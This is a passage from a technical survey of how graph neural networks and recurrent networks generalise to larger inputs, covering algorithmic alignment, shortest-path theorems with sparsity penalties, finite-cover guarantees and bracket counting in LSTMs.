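Networks trained only on paths had an error of 94.5 per cent. A network that always outputs 2 would have about the same error on graphs with a maximum degree of 36. Training on 4-regular graphs, ladders and cycles, which also violate the condition, gave errors of 12.5, 11.0 and 6.4 per cent respectively. Training on trees or general random graphs gave an error of 0.0 per cent.

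The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a complete graph, where every pair of nodes shares an edge, all degrees are equal. The first two coordinates are therefore equal, as are the last two, so complete graphs also fail the condition. Yet networks trained on them had an error of only 0.1 per cent.

For shortest paths, the best training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. The error was 0.0 per cent after training on general random graphs, 8.9 on complete graphs, 19.3 on trees and 33.6 on paths. All these networks used minimum aggregation, so their architecture matched Bellman–Ford equally well. On a path or a tree, only one simple route leads to each node, so a network can fit the data without choosing between routes.

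### Why the virtual node may have learned to square

Alignment could explain why, in an earlier experiment by Rosenbluth and colleagues, a network with a virtual node learned $n^2$ and stayed accurate beyond its training sizes, while GPS did not. The virtual-node network computes $n^2$ with two sums over the nodes, so the MLPs in between only have to pass a number on, which doesn't require fitting a curve. GPS has to square the node count in its final MLP. Like the MLP that learned $x^2$ between 0 and 1, this one follows the curve over the training range and continues in a roughly straight line beyond it.

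This explanation has not been tested. Rosenbluth and colleagues instead attribute the result to uniform expressivity, which also predicts it. They do not examine what the trained MLPs compute.

On this explanation, training still has to keep unwanted powers of $n$ small, because a three-layer network with a summing virtual node in each layer can produce powers up to $n^4$. An $n^4$ term that adds 0.1 per cent to the answer at 50 nodes adds 1.6 per cent at 200.

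### Supervising every step

An architecture that can follow an algorithm may still learn a different computation if it is trained only on final answers. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) therefore trained GNNs to imitate the algorithm's individual steps. At each step, an encoder turns the algorithm's current values into node vectors, a GNN layer called the processor updates them, and a decoder predicts the algorithm's next values. The same processor runs at every step, and another small network determines when to stop.

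Their main experiment combined breadth-first search, which marks the nodes that a source can reach, with Bellman–Ford, which finds their distances from the source. The network also had to predict each node's predecessor, the previous node on the shortest path from the source. Training used 700 graphs of 20 nodes, 100 from each of seven families such as trees, grids and random graphs. The three test sets had 35 graphs each, with 20 nodes per graph in the first, 50 in the second and 100 in the third. The table gives the percentage of predecessors predicted correctly at the last step.

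| Training signal | Aggregation | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of both algorithms | maximum | 96.8 | 93.9 | 88.8 |
| | mean | 93.2 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| | sum | 80.5 | 52.1 | 37.3 |
| Steps of Bellman–Ford only | maximum | 78.3 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| Predecessors only, no intermediate values | maximum | 95.6 | 85.9 | 78.8 |

Maximum aggregation can compute a minimum here, since the network can reverse the signs before and after. At 100 nodes, the choice of aggregation changed the score by 45 points or more. Step-by-step supervision mattered less. A maximum network trained without any intermediate values scored 78.8 per cent, far above the mean and sum networks trained with all of them. Supervising the steps of Bellman–Ford alone added only about two points, and most of the improvement over 78.8 per cent came from learning breadth-first search at the same time.

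However, the comparison between aggregations does not separate the effect of alignment from that of expressivity. Veličković and colleagues used linear maps for both the messages and the updates, so with sum or mean aggregation the whole processor is linear in the node vectors and cannot compute a minimum at any size.

Even the best network scored eight points lower on 100 nodes than on 20. A researcher who worked on these experiments warns in The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* that alignment helps in choosing a class of models, but an expressive GNN can still overfit to the characteristics of its training inputs.

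### Repeating one layer as often as needed

Bellman–Ford needs more rounds on larger graphs, but an ordinary GNN has a fixed number of layers. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, let the network apply one layer repeatedly, with the same weights in every round, and learn when to stop.

After each round $k$, a small network computes a stopping probability $c_k$ from the node vectors. The chance of stopping exactly at round $k$ is

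$$p_k = c_k \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} (1 - c_i),$$

and the output is the average of the node vectors from all rounds, weighted by $p_k$. This average is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the stopping rule without being told the correct number of rounds.

Long runs are difficult because the sigmoid function that produces $c_k$ never reaches exactly 0. If $c_k$ is 0.01 in every round where the network should continue, the network has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 rounds without stopping, but only a 0.7 per cent chance of getting through 500. Tang and colleagues added a mechanism that makes the confidence decay, to allow much longer runs.

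They also dealt with the growth of the numbers themselves. Distances in a large graph can lie far outside the range on which the MLPs trained. Many graph quantities are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all edge weights by $\lambda > 0$ multiplies the answer by $\lambda$. Shortest distances and maximum flows both behave this way. A ReLU network without biases has the same property:

$$f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x).$$

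If such a network has a relative error of 1 per cent on some graph, it has the same relative error after all edge weights grow a thousandfold.

In the node-counting example, removing the bias makes the trained network correct at every size. Training on graphs of 20 nodes allowed every solution of $20w + b = 20$, but without the bias $b$, the only solution is $w = 1$. Removing biases also excludes the network $n - \max(0, n-50)$, which needs a bias to place its bend at 50. But homogeneity concerns the size of the features, and does not by itself guarantee anything about graphs with more nodes or longer paths.

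Tang and colleagues combined both ideas with a layer modelled on Bellman–Ford. Their networks trained on small graphs and generalised well to large ones on several basic graph problems. As far as they knew, no earlier neural network had solved shortest paths on graphs with a diameter above 100.

*Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses less knowledge of the algorithm. Its recurrent GNNs learn from inputs and final answers on small graphs, without intermediate steps, and then run for longer on much larger graphs. Three design choices helped them extrapolate: skip connections that feed the original input back into each round, regularisation of the node states, and messages that depend on both ends of an edge. Rosenbluth and Grohe (2026) proved in *Repetition Makes Perfect* that recurrent GNNs with random initialisation can express every graph algorithm on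 connected graphs.

### Results on the CLRS benchmark

In the CLRS benchmark, networks train on inputs of 16 nodes and are tested on inputs of 64. For each of its 30 algorithms, the benchmark supplies intermediate values, called hints, that networks can train on.

Its standard set-up connects every pair of nodes, because many of the algorithms need global communication. A graph of 64 nodes has 2,016 edges, and one of 1,000 nodes has 499,500. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version with sparse graphs so that researchers could test on much larger inputs.

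Some of the progress on CLRS agrees with the alignment view. Ten of the 30 tasks are sequential, and the usual aggregations ignore order. *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) replaced the aggregation with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the neighbours one after another. The new network clearly outperformed earlier ones on many of the sequential tasks and set a record on Quickselect, where previous attempts had not succeeded. It also did well on many non-sequential algorithms, which we would not have expected from the alignment view.

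Other gains came from parts of the network that have little to do with the steps of the algorithm. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) replaced the usual linear encoder with a GNN and trained it to preserve information about the algorithm's current state. This consistently improved results across a wide range of tasks.

*FloydNet* (2026) describes a network that updates the relation between two nodes by combining their relations to a third, much as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm does for shortest paths. The researchers trained a separate network for each of the 30 tasks and tested them all on larger inputs without hints, extending the tests to 256 nodes. On the maximum subarray problem, the network's internal states corresponded to those of the textbook algorithm. The researchers describe this as consistent with a learned step-by-step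 computation, but not as proof that the network executes the algorithm faithfully.

A network can reproduce every intermediate value, or hint, in training and still fail on larger graphs. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies one such failure in recurrent networks, the premature flood, and classifies it as one of the bad global minima that Yehudai and colleagues described. The failure arises in the hidden state that the network carries from one step to the next, which the hints do not fully determine.

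One proposed remedy is to pass less information from one step to the next. ForgetNet, a 2024 design, discards the hidden state from earlier steps, and another design passes on only discrete values that correspond to the algorithm's own state. The standard SALSA-CLRS baselines also get help at test time that a user could not normally provide, because they run for exactly as many steps as the true algorithm takes.

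*ORION* (2026) applies supervision of exact states to transformers. Its tests include eight CLRS tasks converted to text, again with 16 nodes in training and 64 in testing, and a paper-folding task with one to four folds in training and five to eight in testing.

### Does alignment predict anything?

Critics can object that researchers usually judge alignment after they know the result. If a network generalises, they can easily find an algorithm that its architecture resembles, and if it fails, they can say that the resemblance was too weak. For example, *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) treats success on CLRS as evidence of improved alignment, but alignment measured this way cannot also explain the success.

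The formal definition is less vulnerable, because one can estimate $M$ before training. Xu and colleagues admit that finding the best alignment is hard in general, and compare it to finding the shortest program for a task, but they point out that any alignment with a reasonably small $M$ will do. They used the theory to predict which architectures would learn four kinds of task. They correctly predicted that GNNs would fail to learn subset sum, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some of the given numbers add up to zero. A network they had designed around exhaustive search did learn it. However, these tests did not involve larger inputs.

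Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, test a prediction based on properties of the algorithms that can be calculated without training anything. All nodes of a GNN update at once, so a sequential algorithm, which changes one node at a time, leaves most of the network idle. Alignment therefore predicts that networks should learn a parallel algorithm for the same problem more easily. They found that networks did, and that accuracy outside the training distribution often improved significantly as well.

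The other half of the objection is that alignment requires knowing the algorithm, in which case one could just run it. For some purposes this is not a problem. Wittig and colleagues note that one aim of the field is to build algorithmic reasoning into larger neural systems, where the inputs may not come in the form a textbook algorithm expects. The objection is stronger for problems with no known algorithm. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) examines how much of an algorithm designers must build into the architecture and training before a network executes it reliably. Designing the paper's own network for insertion sort requires knowing most of the algorithm already, because the network handles the movement of numbers separately from the algorithm's control state and restricts what passes between steps to discrete values.

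Partial knowledge is sometimes enough, though. To remove the biases, a designer only needs to know that the answer scales with the edge weights, and can often establish this without an algorithm. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, we can see that doubling every distance doubles the length of the shortest tour without knowing how to find that tour.

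## The case that chosen training data and regularisation can close the gap

Networks with minimum aggregation match the Bellman–Ford algorithm, but when trained only on path graphs they had an error of 33.6 per cent on shortest paths. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) made path graphs almost sufficient by choosing the edge lengths carefully and penalising every nonzero network weight. They prove that any network with a low enough loss on this small training set carries out Bellman–Ford on every graph. Wittig and colleagues extend the approach to a broad class of algorithms.

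### How eight path graphs determine five weights

In Bellman–Ford, the source starts at distance 0. Every other node starts at $\beta$, a number larger than the sum of all edge lengths, which means "not reached yet". The simplest network for one round has five weights, $a$, $b$, $c$, $s$ and $t$:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(c\,\min_{u}\, \sigma(a\,d_u + b\,\ell_{uv} + s) + t\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, $d_u$ is the current distance of $u$ and $\ell_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The minimum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, with $\ell_{vv} = 0$. The setting $a = b = c = 1$, $s = t = 0$ is correct on every graph, and so are other settings, such as $c = 2$, $a = b = \tfrac12$.

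The training set has eight graphs. Four of them consist of the source and one other node, joined by an edge of length 2, 4, 6 or 8. After one round, the other node should have the value $\ell$, the length of its edge. If the minimum comes from the node itself, the network's output depends on $\beta$ but not on $\ell$. If the inner ReLU returns 0, the output is $\sigma(t)$, which doesn't depend on $\ell$ either. Otherwise the output is $cb\,\ell + (cs + t)$. Each of the two constants can be right for at most one of the four lengths, so the formula must be right for at least two. If these are 2 and 4, then

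$$2cb + (cs+t) = 2, \qquad 4cb + (cs+t) = 4,$$

which gives $cb = 1$ and $cs + t = 0$. Any other two lengths give the same result.

The remaining four graphs determine $a$. Each is a path with two edges, of lengths $\ell$ and 0, where $\ell$ is 10, 12, 14 or 16. The network starts from the state after the first round, in which the middle node already has the distance $\ell$, and it should give the end node $\ell$ too. Because the second edge has length 0, $b$ has no effect, and the same argument gives $ca = 1$.

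These equations still allow $a = b = c = 1$, $s = -1$ and $t = 1$. With these values, the network outputs $\max(d, 1)$, which equals the correct distance $d$ at all the nodes considered so far. The appendix excludes this network using an edge of length 0 from the source, but the training set contains no such edge. The conclusion still holds because the theorem also requires a correct output at the source, where this network gives 1 instead of 0.

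The network does not have to fit the eight graphs exactly. If its output is within $\varepsilon/20$ of the right value at every node of these graphs, then on any graph its output for a node at distance $d$ lies between $(1-\varepsilon)d - \varepsilon$ and $(1+\varepsilon)d + \varepsilon$. In an experiment, gradient descent without any penalty brought the five weights close to the predicted values, and the test error fell to 0.0018.

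### Why larger networks need a penalty

In practice, networks have many coordinates per node, and path graphs then no longer determine the weights. For example, a layer can compute two minima and subtract one from the other:

$$h_v = \min_u\,(3d_u + 2\ell_{uv}) - \min_u\,(2d_u + \ell_{uv}).$$

On a path with the source at one end, both minima come from the same node $u$, so the output is $d_u + \ell_{uv}$, which is correct for any edge lengths. But if a node has two neighbours, one at distance 3 from the source with an edge of length 4 and one at distance 5 with an edge of length 1, the right answer is 6. The minima are 17 and 10, so the layer outputs 7. Solutions of this kind could explain why training on paths alone gave such poor results.

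This layer has six nonzero weights, while Bellman–Ford needs only three. Nerem and colleagues therefore add an L0 penalty, $\eta \lVert\theta\rVert_0$, to the average absolute error, where $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. The theorem concerns networks with $L$ layers, whose MLPs have $m$ layers each and whose task is to carry out $K \le L$ rounds of Bellman–Ford.

The proof shows that $mL + mK + K$ nonzero weights are enough to carry out the algorithm exactly. Two of the training graphs show that no accurate network can have fewer. The coefficient $\eta$ is so small that dropping weights reduces the regularisation penalty by less than the resulting errors add to the loss. The theorem assumes that the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its global minimum, with $\varepsilon < \eta$. A single unnecessary weight would add $\eta$ to the loss, so the network cannot have one.

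With so few weights, each of the $K$ rounds reduces to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_u \big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, \ell_{uv}\big),$$

and the path graphs determine what matters about $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$. Take $K = 2$ and a path with edge lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$, starting after the first round. The value at the far end is then

$$\mu_1\mu_2\,\ell_1 + \mu_1\mu_2\nu_1\,\ell_2 + \mu_2\nu_2\,\ell_3,$$

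and it should be $\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3$. Training graphs that differ only in one length force each coefficient to be 1, so $\nu_1 = 1$, $\mu_2 = 1/\mu_1$ and $\nu_2 = \mu_1$. The number $\mu_1$ remains free, but this does no harm. The first round multiplies all distances by $\mu_1$ and the second divides by it again.

The formula for the far end holds only if every minimum comes from the previous node on the path. To deal with exceptions, the training set includes $2K+1$ values of $\ell_1$ for each choice of the other lengths. At most $K$ of these values can fail for each choice, so at least one value works for both of the graphs that the proof compares. For $K = 2$, the whole training set has 18 distinct graphs.

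The stated bound on the relative error is $M\varepsilon$ for every graph, where $M$ is the total number of reachable nodes in the training set, though the proof in the appendix gives $2M\varepsilon$. The factor $M$ appears because the loss is an average over $M$ nodes, and the whole error could be at one of them.

This gives users a check to run after training. They know the global minimum of the loss, $\eta(mL + mK + K)$, so they can calculate how far above it their network's loss is. If the difference is small enough, the error bound holds for graphs of every size.

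The theorem does not establish that training reaches such a low loss. The 2025 abstract is ambiguous on this point because it describes GNNs as "trained to minimize" the loss. In the published version, which has the same title, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the result as a conditional: if a trained GNN minimises the loss, it carries out $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford.

### Experiments with the sparsity penalty

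Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of nonzero weights, because that number does not change when a weight changes slightly. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced this count with an L1 penalty and used squared instead of absolute error. They trained two-layer networks on two rounds of Bellman–Ford and added eight more path graphs to the training set, which made convergence easier.

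They tested on 200 graphs, including short cycles, dense random graphs and complete graphs with up to 200 nodes. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. A second test used sparse random graphs with an average degree of 5. The networks ran once, to compute two rounds of Bellman–Ford, or three times in succession, to compute six. The table gives their errors in per cent.

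| Rounds and penalty | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, no penalty | 2.02 | 2.42 | 1.83 |
| Two rounds, L1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Six rounds, no penalty | 6.17 | 8.81 | 9.51 |
| Six rounds, L1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Over two rounds, even the network without a penalty was off by only about 2 per cent, and its error did not grow with the size of the graph. This is expected because, with an average degree of 5, only about 30 nodes lie within two steps of any node, whether the graph has 100 nodes or 1,000, so each output depends on about the same amount of information. The penalty made a larger difference on dense graphs and over six rounds.

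How much the penalty helped also depended on the network. On sparse graphs with 1,000 nodes, it reduced the error of a one-layer network more than a hundredfold, from 0.0071 to 0.00006. For a two-layer network that passed a single number per node between its layers, the error fell only from 0.0308 to 0.0180.

Training error also did not predict test error for the one-layer networks. It was 0.002 both with and without the L1 penalty, but test error on the mixed set of 200 graphs was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it. Nerem and colleagues report that the L0-regularised loss of the networks with the L1 penalty fell within the range their theorem requires.

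### A finite cover for graphs of every size

The shortest-path proof depends on the details of Bellman–Ford. The general theorem of Wittig and colleagues uses only a distance between inputs, where an input is a graph together with one of its nodes. Its proof has three steps.

The first step is to choose $N$ training inputs such that every possible input lies within distance $r$ of one of them. This set is called a cover, and the smallest possible $N$ is the covering number. Mean aggregation gives the same result for a node with 3 red neighbours out of 10 as for a node with 300 out of 1,000. So if the features and the number of layers are bounded, a finite set of training inputs can cover every node in every graph, even though there are infinitely many graphs.

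The second step limits how quickly the network's output can change. From the weights, one can calculate an upper bound $B_f$ on the network's Lipschitz constant. For an MLP, this could be the product of the norms of its weight matrices. If $B^*$ is a similar bound for the target, the loss includes the penalty

$$\eta \max(0,\; B_f - B^*).$$

The third step adds up the errors. For an input $x$ and the nearest training input $x_i$, the difference between the network $f$ and the target $f^*$ satisfies

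$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le \underbrace{|f(x) - f(x_i)|}_{\le\, B_f r} + \underbrace{|f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)|}_{\le\, N\varepsilon'} + \underbrace{|f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|}_{\le\, B^* r},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the regularised loss. The middle term contains $N$ because the loss averages over $N$ examples. For instance, with $B^* = 2$, $r = 0.01$, $N = 500$, $\eta = 1$ and a loss of 0.00001, the error is at most about $0.02 + 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.045$ on every graph.

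The argument excludes bad global minima such as the network that adds a million to its answer on any unseen pattern. The unseen pattern lies within $r$ of a training example, so the output would have to change by a million over that short distance, which would make $B_f$ enormous. The penalty is needed to exclude this network because its training error is zero.

The theorem requires networks that approximate the target while their computed bound $B_f$ stays at or below $B^*$. This is stricter than requiring the true Lipschitz constant to stay low. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that a useful bound of this kind is hard to obtain for standard MLPs when the target is not one of the available networks. They point to special architectures that limit the bound.

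### Truncated PageRank and other examples

Wittig and colleagues illustrate the theorem with PageRank, which scores nodes by repeatedly passing scores between neighbours. Their version gives every node the score 1 at the start. In each of $K$ rounds, the new score of a node $u$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(u) = 1 - \xi + \xi\,\bar{p}(u),$$

where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and $\bar{p}(u)$ is the average of the neighbours' current scores, weighted by the edge weights. A mean GNN with $K$ layers computes this exactly. Each round shrinks differences by a factor of $\xi$, so stopping after $K$ rounds changes the final score by at most $\xi^K$. For $\xi = 0.5$, seven rounds bring this below 0.01 on a graph of any size. The finite-cover theorem then bounds the error of the trained network, again for all sizes at once. Adding the two errors gives a single bound on the distance from the full, untruncated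 score.

As written, however, the example is trivial. If all scores are 1, their average is 1, so every node keeps the score $1 - \xi + \xi = 1$ and a network that always outputs 1 solves the task. The reasoning becomes useful if the constant term differs between nodes, for example $(1-\xi)s_u$ with a feature $s_u$ between 0 and 1. A mean GNN can still compute the result, and the bound $\xi^K$ still holds.

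The usual PageRank formula instead divides each neighbour's score by that neighbour's own degree. On a star with $k$ leaves, the centre's score after one round is $1 - \xi + \xi k$. This grows without limit as $k$ increases, so the finite-cover theorem does not apply to this form of PageRank.

Other examples are less problematic. A minimum GNN can carry out $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford, and many dynamic programs can be restated as shortest-path problems. In the 0–1 knapsack problem, one chooses items with given weights and values to maximise their total value while keeping their total weight within a capacity. The best selection is a shortest path in a graph with a node for each pair of "items considered so far" and "weight used so far". If the number of items is bounded, the theorem covers arbitrarily large capacities.

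The number of items must be bounded because the number of rounds $K$ is fixed in advance. The same restriction applies to shortest paths. On a path with 1,000 nodes, a two-round network can be perfectly accurate by the theorem's standard without finding the distance to any node more than two steps from the source. Nerem and colleagues handle longer paths by running their networks repeatedly, which works well as long as each run is accurate enough.

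### How large the cover can be

The general theorem guarantees that a suitable training set exists but does not construct one. Wittig and colleagues note that finding a cover can take a lot of computation, and they do not claim that the required graphs are small in practice. A finite training set has a largest graph, but the theorem does not give its size.

A crude count suggests that covers can be huge. Suppose every node is red or blue, and we round the share of red neighbours to the nearest tenth. For a one-layer mean GNN, there are then $2 \cdot 11 = 22$ kinds of node. A second layer depends on the share of a node's neighbours that belongs to each of these 22 kinds, which gives $\binom{31}{10}$, or about 44 million, possibilities if we count in tenths. A better cover would merge kinds that are nearly the same, and one graph can contain many kinds of node, but the number still grows very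 quickly with depth.

For shortest paths, Wittig and colleagues avoid the problem with a much smaller training set that they construct explicitly. It has only $K + 1$ path graphs, so three are enough for two rounds. They also replace the L0 penalty with a weighted L1 penalty, which gradient descent can minimise directly. If the loss of a $K$-layer minimum GNN is within $\varepsilon < \tfrac12$ of its global minimum, then its error on a $K$-step distance $x$ is at most

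$$\varepsilon\,(x + 1)$$

on every graph. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a distance of 100, the error is at most 1.01.

An L1 penalty normally pulls weights away from their correct values, as an L2 penalty did in the node-counting example. Measuring the loss with absolute error can prevent this. Suppose a network with a single weight $w$ outputs $wx$ on an edge of length $x$ and should output $x$. Its loss is $|wx - x| + \eta|w|$. Lowering $w$ from 1 to $1 - \delta$ reduces the penalty by $\eta\delta$ but increases the error by $\delta x$, so $w = 1$ is the exact minimum whenever $x > \eta$. With squared error, the minimum would be at $w = 1 - \eta/(2x^2)$, which is always slightly too low.

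Long training edges therefore protect the correct solution, but the theorem needs edge lengths and a coefficient $\eta$ that both grow exponentially with $K$. If the lengths doubled with each round, 20 more rounds would make them about a million times longer. Wittig and colleagues say such growth may be prohibitive in some settings, and outline ways around it. The proof also assumes that the network has exactly $K$ layers and aggregates only one number per node, whereas the earlier theorem allows more and wider layers.

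### Node degree has no finite cover

A one-layer sum GNN can compute a node's degree exactly on every graph. But Wittig and colleagues prove that, unless degrees are bounded, the finite-cover theorem cannot apply to any class of networks that includes this function.

Every node in a complete graph with $n$ nodes has degree $n - 1$. If the degree is $\Lambda$-Lipschitz with respect to some distance, nodes from complete graphs of different sizes are at least $1/\Lambda$ apart, because their degrees differ by at least 1. For a radius below $1/\Lambda$, no example can cover complete graphs of two different sizes. The training set would therefore need a separate example for every size, which would make it infinite.

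A function with a finite Lipschitz constant can vary only by a limited amount around each of finitely many examples, so it is bounded. The theorem therefore does not cover degree or any other target that grows without limit, including the number of nodes, its square, and the other targets in Rosenbluth's experiments. Sum aggregation, which is essential for computing many of these, loses the guarantee because it passes on how many neighbours a node has, which is also why it is useful.

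This does not make such targets unlearnable. In the edge-counting example, two kinds of regular graph were enough to determine both weights of a linear network, which was then correct at every size. Wittig and colleagues describe these targets only as "(possibly) not learnable". In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they call their conditions for learning "necessary", but they prove only that the conditions are sufficient.

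Part of the difficulty comes from how error is measured. The general theorem guarantees an additive error below $\varepsilon$ on all graphs. For an unbounded target such as degree, this would require perfect weights, for the same reason as in node counting. The shortest-path theorem avoids this problem because its error bound grows in proportion to the distance.

### Tests on up to 1,024 nodes

Wittig and colleagues tested the shortest-path theorem with networks of two and three layers, which had to carry out two and three rounds of Bellman–Ford respectively. They trained the networks on path graphs from the theorem and tested them on three collections: random graphs with constant average degree, random graphs without that restriction, and a more varied mixture. The table gives the range of average errors over the three collections.

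| Test nodes | Source marked | Source not marked |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0032–0.0035 | 0.84–0.97 |
| 256 | 0.0033–0.0037 | 0.84–0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.0030–0.0038 | 0.82–0.99 |

The networks in the last column were standard GNNs without information about which node was the source. They failed because they were not expressive enough. For example, on a cycle whose edges all have the same length, such a network gives every node the same vector, although the nodes are at different distances from the source. These networks also had a much higher training loss, so they had not fitted even the small graphs. Wittig and colleagues prove that even marking a single node is not enough to compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of edges that connects all nodes, and they describe a more expressive architecture that can compute it.

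When the network was given the source, its error did not increase with the number of nodes, whether or not the average degree stayed constant. This fits the earlier evidence that a change in degree is harmful mainly when it changes the values inside the network, since a minimum over neighbours does not grow with their number.

A second experiment compared penalties on the mixed collection, at five sizes from 64 to 1,024 nodes. The error was 0.0032 to 0.0033 with the new weighted penalty from the theorem, and an ordinary L1 penalty did nearly as well, at 0.0053 to 0.0061. With an L2 penalty, the error was between 0.013 and 0.037. The L2 average at 64 nodes was 0.0336 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0503. Two runs with errors near 0.005 and one near 0.09 would produce these figures, so an L2 penalty seems to work in some runs and fail in others.

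Gradient descent evidently finds good solutions when $K$ is 2 or 3. These tests provide little evidence about larger $K$, where the training edges become extremely long. Wittig and colleagues state that they do not guarantee that gradient-based training will reliably converge to weights that generalise.

### Networks with random features

Nerem and colleagues extend the finite-cover argument to GNNs whose nodes start with random features. Because training can use only a finite number $S$ of random draws for each graph, the loss compares the average output over $S$ draws with the correct answer. It also includes the same kind of Lipschitz penalty as before.

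They prove that for any accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a finite training set and a loss threshold such that, if $S$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every network whose loss is below the threshold has an error below $\varepsilon$ on graphs of all sizes. The guarantee holds for all weight settings at once. A guarantee for one setting fixed in advance would not be enough, because training chooses the weights using the same random draws.

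The theorem covers networks with bounded weights and a mean readout. The target must also change little between graphs with a similar mixture of neighbourhoods, once random features are included. This condition excludes the targets used to show that such networks are not universal across sizes.

In one experiment, Nerem and colleagues tested size generalisation directly, although the training graphs were random and not a cover. The task was to find bridges, which are edges whose removal splits a connected graph in two. They trained on graphs of 16 or 32 nodes and tested on graphs of 512, with separate networks for bridges that cut off exactly 4, 5 or 6 nodes. Each network combined 16 random colourings of the nodes.

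Without colours, the network gave every edge the same score, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. Adding colours improved its accuracy on the large graphs, and accuracy rose with the number of colours. Bridges that cut off more nodes remained harder to find.

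## Evidence from sequence models tested on longer inputs

Length generalisation means that a model trained on short sequences stays accurate on sequences longer than any in training. For some tasks, researchers know exact weights that solve them at every length, so they can compare a trained network with a correct one of the same architecture.

A standard test is the language $a^nb^n$, the set of all strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The string "aabb" belongs to it, but "aab" and "abab" do not. A network has to count without limit to recognise the language at every length, as in the node-counting task.

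### Counting with recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector, with the same weights at every step. In an LSTM, each coordinate of the memory $c$ changes according to

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t.$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1. All three depend on the current symbol and the previous state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that an LSTM counts exactly if both gates equal 1 and $g_t$ is $+1$ for every a and $-1$ for every b. The memory then holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the same weights work at every length.

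Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 100. It was correct up to $n = 256$, but beyond that it rejected $a^nb^n$ and for a while accepted $a^nb^{n+1}$ instead. The network had learned to count, but not precisely. A gate stays below 1 for any finite input, so a trained network might add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, its counter would be too high by one. The real mismatch was probably smaller. If the network failed just above $n = 256$ because its counter was off by half a count, the mismatch was about 0.002 per pair of symbols.

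They also trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar architecture whose state always stays between $-1$ and 1, so it cannot count without limit at finite precision. It accepted strings with one b too many from $n = 39$, well inside the training range. This agrees with Rosenbluth's claim that expressive architectures generalise better, although the LSTM did not learn the exact solution either.

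El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, studied a network simple enough to show what training misses. Its state is a single number $h$, and the network has no nonlinearity:

$$h_t = U h_{t-1} + a \ \text{ after "("}, \qquad h_t = U h_{t-1} + b \ \text{ after ")"}.$$

The state should end at 0 exactly when a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order. El-Naggar and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if $U = 1$ and $b = -a$.

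Strings of at most four brackets are enough to derive the conditions. The string "()" must give 0, so $b = -Ua$. The string "(())" then gives $Ua(U^2 - 1)$, which must also be 0. A single bracket of either kind must not give 0, so neither $a$ nor $U$ can be 0. $U$ is therefore either 1 or $-1$. But $U = -1$ would give 0 on "((", which is unbalanced, so $U$ must be 1.

El-Naggar and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a string has more opening than closing brackets, using ten networks for each training length. All of them classified the training strings perfectly, but their accuracy fell on longer strings.

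| Length of training strings | Accuracy at 20 brackets | Accuracy at 50 brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 92.7% |

The weights came closer to the two conditions as the training strings got longer, but generally did not meet them. One reason is that the training task depends only on the sign of $h$, so many weights fit short strings. For example, $a = 1$, $U = 0.9$ and $b = -1.2$ classify every string of two brackets correctly. On "((())", which has three opening and two closing brackets, they give $h = -0.085$, which has the wrong sign.

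Errors depend on how high a network has to count as well as on the input's length. The earlier *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) tested networks on bracket strings that were all 2,000 symbols long but differed in how many brackets were open at once. LSTMs and GRUs did better when fewer brackets were open, which kept the count lower. A forget gate $f_t$ slightly below 1 would have this effect, because it removes a fixed fraction of the count at every step.

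### A correct LSTM that standard objectives rank below a wrong one

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, attribute such failures to the training objective rather than to too little training or an unlucky initialisation. They built an LSTM by hand that handles $a^nb^n$ perfectly for every $n$, and compared its loss with that of trained networks.

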